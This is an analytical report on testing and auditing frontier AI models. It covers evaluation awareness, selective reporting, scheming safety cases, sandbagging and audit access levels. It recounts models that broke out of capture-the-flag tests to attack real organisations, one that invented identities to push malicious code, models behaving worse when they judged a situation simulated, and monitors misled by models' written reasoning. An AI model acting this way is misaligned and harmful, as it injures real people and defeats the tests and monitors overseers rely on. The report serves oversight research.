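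A developer that wants to release a model therefore has a reason to end elicitation early, and no one can tell from a low score alone whether it did. An aircraft maker can't pass a wing by testing it at half the required load, because the rules fix the load. The EU's Code of Practice leaves more room for judgment, because its standard is "state-of-the-art" elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers.

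In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods, though OpenAI did not specify which techniques it had used in which tests of GPT-5. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These companies may have tested their models thoroughly, but readers could not tell from their reports whether a low score reflected a model's limited ability or inadequate elicitation.

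Elicitation also helps explain why two honest testers can get very different results. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had allowed more computing power and tested an earlier version of o3, while Epoch used a newer set of problems. The lower figure was more useful to a customer choosing a product, but the higher one would matter more for a safety decision because it was closer to what the technology could do with enough computing power.

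### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Developers can also make a model look better than it is by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one, producing a public ranking. The researchers found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

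This is the best-of-ten problem from animal testing. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The website's operators replied that any developer could submit several versions, and that scores for unreleased models would be of little use to the public. Their reply addresses the complaint about favouritism better than the statistical one. Collecting fresh votes on the chosen version would remove most of the effect of luck on its score.

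The rules for safety tests have since become stricter. The EU Code, published a few months after the paper, calls for developers to give the AI Office all relevant results from their risk tests. OpenAI has also advised outside evaluators to explain how they checked whether a result was distorted because the model refused to do the task or exploited a flaw in the scoring instead. Neither document stops a company from choosing the best version of its model for a public leaderboard.

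### Two testers, one model

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended. A favourable result from a competitor is fairly persuasive, but the scenarios were artificial, Claude models did much of the scoring, and Anthropic's setup may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models.

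Outside evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted by Ivanov. Anthropic released the model on February 5, so Apollo had less than half of the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests. Apollo did not reach a conclusion about the model's alignment, partly because the model so often recognised that it was being tested, a problem that more time might not have solved.

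The UK AI Security Institute tested two later Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, for willingness to sabotage safety research and found that neither did so spontaneously. This fits Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which described Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model but said it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles.

The two organisations' detailed results look less alike. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the company's report. When AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. Both results can be true because the tests measured different behaviour. But someone who read only Anthropic's figure would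 think the newer model was safer in every way, which is a good reason to have a second team design its own tests.

Unequal access can make such comparisons harder. In an earlier study, AISI could read the full reasoning text that Anthropic's models produced while working, but not the full reasoning text of OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI would therefore have been less likely to find out if GPT-5 had identified the situation as a test.

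### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, several models broke out of their tests and into real systems. Most were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice network to find hidden data. OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its test agents had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported the same month that it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

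UK AISI had a similar incident, although it had deliberately allowed internet access. It ran one exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm.

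In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face break-in more a containment story than an attacker story. Anthropic acknowledges that better containment would have prevented its four incidents too. But poor containment doesn't explain why the models kept attacking once they were out.

Earlier assessments had predicted the type of behaviour fairly well, but not its severity. Anthropic had reported that its models took reckless shortcuts and made excuses for breaking rules. In its September assessment of the four incidents, however, it wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never run an exercise in which the task had no permitted solution and the signs of whether the network was real were mixed.

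When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, two runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. The earlier tests therefore seem to have missed it because they lacked the right conditions, and repeating them would probably not have helped. The 82% figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this in use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs respectively.

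Anthropic had also passed up a version of Mythos 5 that might have behaved better. It trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more pleasant to use, and now considers the choice a mistake.

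Tests can easily miss small differences between versions of a model. If one version breaks a rule in 5% of cases and another in 8%, a test with 200 runs of each would rank them the wrong way round about one time in ten.

Other failures have appeared only in longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work for long periods. When employees began using it, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company turned those failures into new tests, much as Anthropic did after its incidents. These tests should catch repeats, but they may miss kinds of failure that have not yet occurred.

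### Volkswagen's diesel cars

All of this assumes that a product behaves much the same in a test as in use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In the official US emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. US law calls this kind of software a defeat device.

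Researchers at West Virginia University were not looking for fraud when they found the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid them to measure diesel exhaust on American roads. They put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove one of the cars from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Both Volkswagens passed tests in a California laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly met the limit on the road.

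The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but new measurements still showed high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

European officials knew before the scandal that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and they began work on a road test in 2011. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass the road test as well as the laboratory test. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later about 1.5 times. Testers measure the exhaust in ordinary traffic, so they can catch a defeat device without knowing how it works.

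AI evaluators cannot copy this as easily, because a model may do something dangerous only once in a million tasks, whereas a dirty engine pollutes on nearly every journey. Some tests would also be too dangerous if they were fully realistic. To find out for certain whether a model would attack real people, a tester would have to give it the chance to attack real people, as AISI did by accident.

### Models that suspect a test

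Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has become common in recent models. When AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

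Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. The company examined activity inside the model and counted only the runs in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a critic writing as cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way the choices changed, or by how much. This omission makes the 43% very hard to use, because a model will look too safe if it behaves better when it suspects a test, and too dangerous if it behaves worse.

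A model may behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. The blogger peralice reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs of a task. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The results cover one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

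*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test moved results in opposite directions, depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. A model may therefore do badly on a test because it has guessed the purpose wrongly.

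Mythos 5 also behaved worse when it believed a situation was artificial. In every run of Anthropic's exercise in which it did serious harm, it had written that at least part of the situation was fake. AISI's researchers saw much the same in their simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They sensibly advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says it is in a simulation, since models made the same claim while attacking real companies.

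### How this differs from a defeat device

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and investigators could look for it in the code. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI writing software for that purpose. It learns from a great deal of text, some of it about AI tests, and is trained on many simulated tasks. If the emails in a test read as if a machine had written them, the model may infer that it is being tested. That inference is often correct and isn't dishonest in itself. Punishing developers for it, as the law punishes the use of defeat devices, would penalise them for building perceptive models. It would be much more reasonable to punish a developer that deliberately trained a model to behave well only when it recognised a test.

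The difference matters for blame, but much less for how far a test result can be relied on. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always follows the rule in those, testers will see it break the rule only 2% of the time. Running the test 10,000 times would give a very precise estimate of that 2% rate, but wouldn't show the 10% rate in real tasks.

An outside evaluator using similar tests would also get about 2%. The two results would seem to confirm each other, as the results of two nuclear computer codes can when the codes share an equation. Independence protects against a tester who wants a good result, but here both testers could be honest and still be misled by their similar tests.

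A model's answers may depend on who runs the test. Transluce, an independent laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. A company's own testers might therefore see slightly better behaviour than its customers do.

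More realistic tests are somewhat harder for models to recognise. UK AISI built a test that simulates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models suspected they were being tested much less often than in the open-source version it was based on. When AISI asked four models from 2025 to tell its tests from real work, they did little better than chance. Newer models may well do better, so evaluators will have to keep measuring how well models can tell the difference.

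Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to tell whether a model has improved. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did far less harm than Mythos 5 in simulations, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. In Anthropic's simulations, they were less likely to conclude that the situation was fake, which supports the training explanation, but they may have had suspicions that they did not write down. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing.

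### Training records, internal analysis and real use

Training records can show whether a company rewarded the wrong behaviour. Anthropic searched its records for cases where Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying its surroundings were simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of training episodes, mostly in faulty exercises whose intended solution was unavailable. This is useful evidence that no ordinary test would provide. Yet the behaviour became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the incident.

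Researchers can also study the activity inside a model, which may reveal suspicions that it never writes down. *Evaluation Awareness*, another unofficial summary, reports that Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in about 29% of test transcripts for Mythos Preview. But these signals need interpretation. After the 2026 incidents, internal analysis only "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5 was less sure that its surroundings were simulated than it claimed. A more decisive experiment would be to suppress the signal associated with suspicion and rerun the test to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

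The written reasoning is easier to read, but Anthropic came to trust it less. In July the company said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own accounts.

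The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which are programs that look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the company ran it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, but about half when researchers removed the written reasoning. Other monitors, including new ones designed to stop a model during a task, caught the behaviour. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

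The nearest equivalent to driving a car on the road is real use of a model, and OpenAI has found a way to draw on it before a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers take past conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. They then count the bad answers to forecast how common these will be after release. Because the conversations are real, the new model has fewer cues that it is being tested. OpenAI can later compare the forecast with what happened, as banks do with their trading models. According to The Decoder, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

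Deployment simulation is probably the best method so far for measuring common faults, but it works poorly for rare ones. It cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). A fault that occurred once in 400,000 messages would therefore go unmeasured, but a service handling a billion messages a day would produce it 2,500 times daily.

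Past conversations also reveal little about uses that nobody has tried yet. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, similarly objects that checking random samples of real use doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Monitoring after release may also detect a problem only once it has caused harm. Because the developer holds the conversations, an outside evaluator cannot repeat the forecast without its help.

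## Outside review of AI developers' internal evidence

Besides records of real conversations, AI developers keep private their training records, logs of what AI agents have done on the company's own systems, and the unredacted versions of their safety reports. An outsider can check claims based on this material by reading what the company has written about it, asking for the records, or working temporarily in the company's offices.

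### Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company reasons that to cause such harm, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It tested for both and concluded that the model lacked the necessary abilities. It did not try to prove that the model's aims are good.

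If severe harm requires both abilities, ruling out either one is enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined that premise along with the rest of the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, using Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield helped devise.

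The reviewers first read the case separately, so that nobody's opinion would influence the others'. They then checked its definitions and logic, worked out for themselves how the model might do harm, judged how strongly the test results supported the claims, and wrote three counter-arguments. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. They worked almost entirely from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

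Some of the problems the reviewers found were in the case's wording, which determines what a manager could use it for. The company did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini.

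Their objection about stealth is more serious. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers looked for cases where people did great damage without that skill. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

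Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it is a poor example of severe harm, and CrowdStrike is a better one. Both were accidents, which arguably strengthens the point. If a harmful change can get past ordinary checks when nobody is trying to hide it, a model might not need exceptional stealth to get one through.

The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show top-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers also pointed out that AI developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case requires the model to lack. They wanted the company to say what results would invalidate the case.

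The review has weaknesses. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, though the case may have been only a research exercise. They could not tell whether the missing hazard analysis existed. They counted the lack of proof against sandbagging as a gap, but it isn't clear that anyone yet knows how to provide such proof. The gaps they found in the argument do not show that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis, instead of spending time reconstructing it.

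### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues that the risk from a model is low and sets out its evidence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports with much better access than Barrett and colleagues had.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might, for example, undermine safety research or poison the training data of later models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and samples of test data. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions.

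One of these concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the best example so far of what an outside reviewer can add, because no reader of the published report could have known to doubt the first answer.

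METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR managed to interview only one before publishing. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies, though an interview with one volunteer is weak evidence about a whole company.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. The drop is encouraging but hard to interpret, because an issue counts as resolved whether the company ran a new experiment or reworded a sentence.

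The next review came too late to influence a release. METR began its official review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, six days after the model's release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that is not available before a release.

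METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the alignment tests, which evaluation awareness might have distorted, and about the weak evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions privately. In one answer, it said that an experiment on hiding suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at hiding them than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide such tasks and slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments, which seems the right response.

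The weakest part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but five had originally answered something other than "unlikely". The company went back to those five to clarify their answers, and one never directly answered the question again.

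The lowest probability participants could choose was "below 50%". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely. Participants also read in the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a risk threshold, and METR thought this might nudge them towards reassuring answers.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's own evidence did not justify the conclusion that the risk was very low, but agreed with that conclusion. METR based this judgment on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR said it expected Anthropic to update the public report.

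Such reviews remain optional. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of that report but had not. Others can still comment. After a review of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments.

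### From a chat window to the model's internals

A reviewer who wants to examine more than documents needs access to the model. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say exactly what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make the term more precise.

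At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators have black-box access, so they can send the model questions and read its answers. They may also get a version that does not refuse harmful requests, or access to the model's written reasoning. At AL2, they have grey-box access, so they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and train the model further on their own examples. At AL3, they have white-box access, so they can examine and change the activity inside the model.

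The extra access can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This works only for an answer the evaluator has thought of, which is one reason to examine the model's internal activity as well.

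Evaluators also get more information about the model at each higher level. At the minimal level, a company might list its safeguards and give yes-or-no assurances about its own tests. OpenAI did something like this for METR, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the highest level, a company would hand over full test reports and let evaluators query its training data under supervision. An assurance is easy for the company to give, but the evaluator has to trust the evidence that the evaluation is supposed to check.

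The time outside evaluators have matters as much as their access. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, far less than the Code's 20 business days. More time doesn't fully make up for poor access, and an evaluator with only a few days may be unable to use detailed information. But during a long evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one tested.

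Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes, though EU officials may not share this reading. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. That seems a sensible starting point, since a company could otherwise describe almost any access as appropriate.

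### How much confidence an audit can give

Testing one model thoroughly may still give a misleading picture of the company. A developer may carefully control its public chatbot while using a more capable internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can rely on an auditor's conclusion.

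| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests, some internal documents, company statements | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box tests, safety cases, decision records, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
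| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box tests, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment began soon, but they were uncertain about both.

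At the first two levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Such audits are useful against carelessness and honest mistakes, which may well be the more common problem, but they would be much weaker against deliberate fraud like that at Industrial Bio-Test.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. The paper's many co-authors included people from METR and other organisations that evaluate AI. Their experience is valuable, but they may benefit if companies buy more audits, which is a reason to have someone else assess the quality of the audits, as the paper recommends.

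### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments.

The first review was at Anthropic in March 2026. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents, and staff were available to answer his questions. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None of them severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 report. One person working for three weeks could not have established that there were no other vulnerabilities.

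The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits to clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier versions of their report. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

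Both companies have since promised more access. Dario Amodei said Anthropic would give an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also committed to employee-like access.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous because developers change their models and safeguards so often. The NRC already stations at least two inspectors at each US nuclear plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. Shorter visits are cheaper, but a company that knows the date can make itself look better beforehand, and a company that decides whether to invite anyone may do so only when it expects a good result. Evaluators who stay for years may grow friendly with the people they are checking. Rotating them would help, as would having colleagues outside the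 company review their findings.

### Publishing and acting on the findings

The developer and the evaluators have to agree beforehand on how much to publish: nothing, only a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months.

Some developers may agree to a review only if they can block the report. This would bring back selective reporting. If ten companies hosted reviews and three blocked bad reports, the public would see only the seven good ones and might conclude that the whole industry was doing well. One compromise would let a company block the report but require the evaluators to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. Readers would then know that three reports were missing, much as a trial register shows which trials never published their results.

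Redaction causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Amodei proposed that Anthropic could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are just unfavourable. The commercial category needs the most scrutiny, because an embarrassing finding can easily lose a company customers and so could be classed as commercially sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the problem by stating whether the redactions affect their conclusions. METR did this for the five redactions in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report and judged that the public would not have learned much more about the risk from the missing passages. In the OpenAI investigation, by contrast, the company could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

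Someone also has to act on the findings. METR's public account of the Anthropic exercise mentions no formal procedure for cases where the company refuses to fix a serious problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators report first to a named senior employee, who must oversee the response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. As the system matures, problems that this step failed to resolve would go to a government agency. A written duty to pass on concerns would also have made it harder for Boeing's approval unit to stay silent about MCAS.

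The last step will be the hardest to get companies to accept while assessments are voluntary, because a developer that invites evaluators in would face a risk of government action that its less open competitors avoid. Protecting individual evaluators who report dangers to the authorities would achieve part of the same purpose.

### Secrets, lawsuits and cost

Developers worry most that outside review will leak their secrets. An evaluator with access to a model's internals might be able to work out the model's size and design, and one who sits in the developer's office will overhear things unrelated to the review. Thieves could also steal the evaluator's login details.

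Working on site solves part of this problem. The evaluator can use a company computer, in a separate room if necessary, and take nothing away without permission. Lawyers in American patent cases already read their opponents' source code on secured computers that log every inspection. Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for about a year. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators might pose less risk to trade secrets than employees who can move directly to a competitor.

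The legal risk is harder to remove, because a court may order the company to hand over a document in which an evaluator recorded that a safeguard failed. A court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a security breach. A contract can require the evaluator to warn the company about such an order and to seek confidential treatment, but it can't erase the finding. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept this risk. They are right, because a review that could never embarrass the company would not reassure outsiders.

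Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which California's main duties begin. The time required of engineers and security staff, and any delay to a release, may be a bigger burden. Standard contracts and a single company contact for the evaluators would reduce the work, and a permanent team would avoid repeating the setup for each visit.

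### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can influence the result even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose three honest auditors use methods that would catch a particular flaw 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. A company with some idea of their reputations can pick the first. If it also pays the fee, the other two have a reason to become less thorough. Under both the new Illinois audits and the White House accord, the company may hire its own reviewer.

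Brundage and colleagues criticise the present arrangements because evaluators depend on the goodwill of a few developers for access and sometimes for funding, usually under confidential contracts. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company may hesitate to publish harsh findings if it hopes to test the company's next model. The paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for standard terms that would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. An independent body that assigned auditors to companies would deal with selection more directly.

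The right to publish is just as important. Under its agreements for the two 2026 reviews, METR could say publicly that it was reviewing Anthropic's reports, but Anthropic could veto publication of the reviews. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR rephrased only one minor issue, in the sabotage review, to protect confidential information. In future, METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions. It has already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire and let METR publish without their approval.

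A shortage of qualified people makes strict rules on independence harder to impose. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing a single published safety case, and some of the team had never worked on one before. Giving ten developers two permanent evaluators each, similar to the inspectors at nuclear plants, would take 20 people, some with skills comparable to those of senior AI researchers. Developers want to hire the same people. Banning anyone who had ever worked for a developer would leave very few, so Charnock and colleagues prefer disclosure of past ties and waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs with developers.

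Independent reviewers are of little use without the expertise and time to do the work, as the Nimrod safety case showed. Separate organisations could each supply part of that expertise, such as biology or computer security.

### What internal auditors can do

A separate team inside the company can do some of the work. It can see confidential material without new contracts, check every version of a model and follow up on whether engineers have fixed a fault. It can also keep complete records of tests, including failed ones, which an outside auditor could later sample. The White House accord calls for such a team at each company.

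Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews the company's risk reports. METR, an outside reviewer, read drafts of the team's reviews and then raised significant issues of its own. The internal team didn't necessarily miss these issues, because the two reviews overlapped in time and the team may have raised some of the same points. But outsiders can bring different assumptions, and Barrett and colleagues think they can reveal problems that people inside a company have come to regard as normal.

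Internal auditors depend on the company for their pay and promotion, and managers can overrule them or keep their reports private. Reporting directly to the board would protect them from the managers whose work they check, but not from pressure by the board to release the next model on time. They therefore cannot give the public independent assurance that a safeguard works, although they can tell the board when one has failed.
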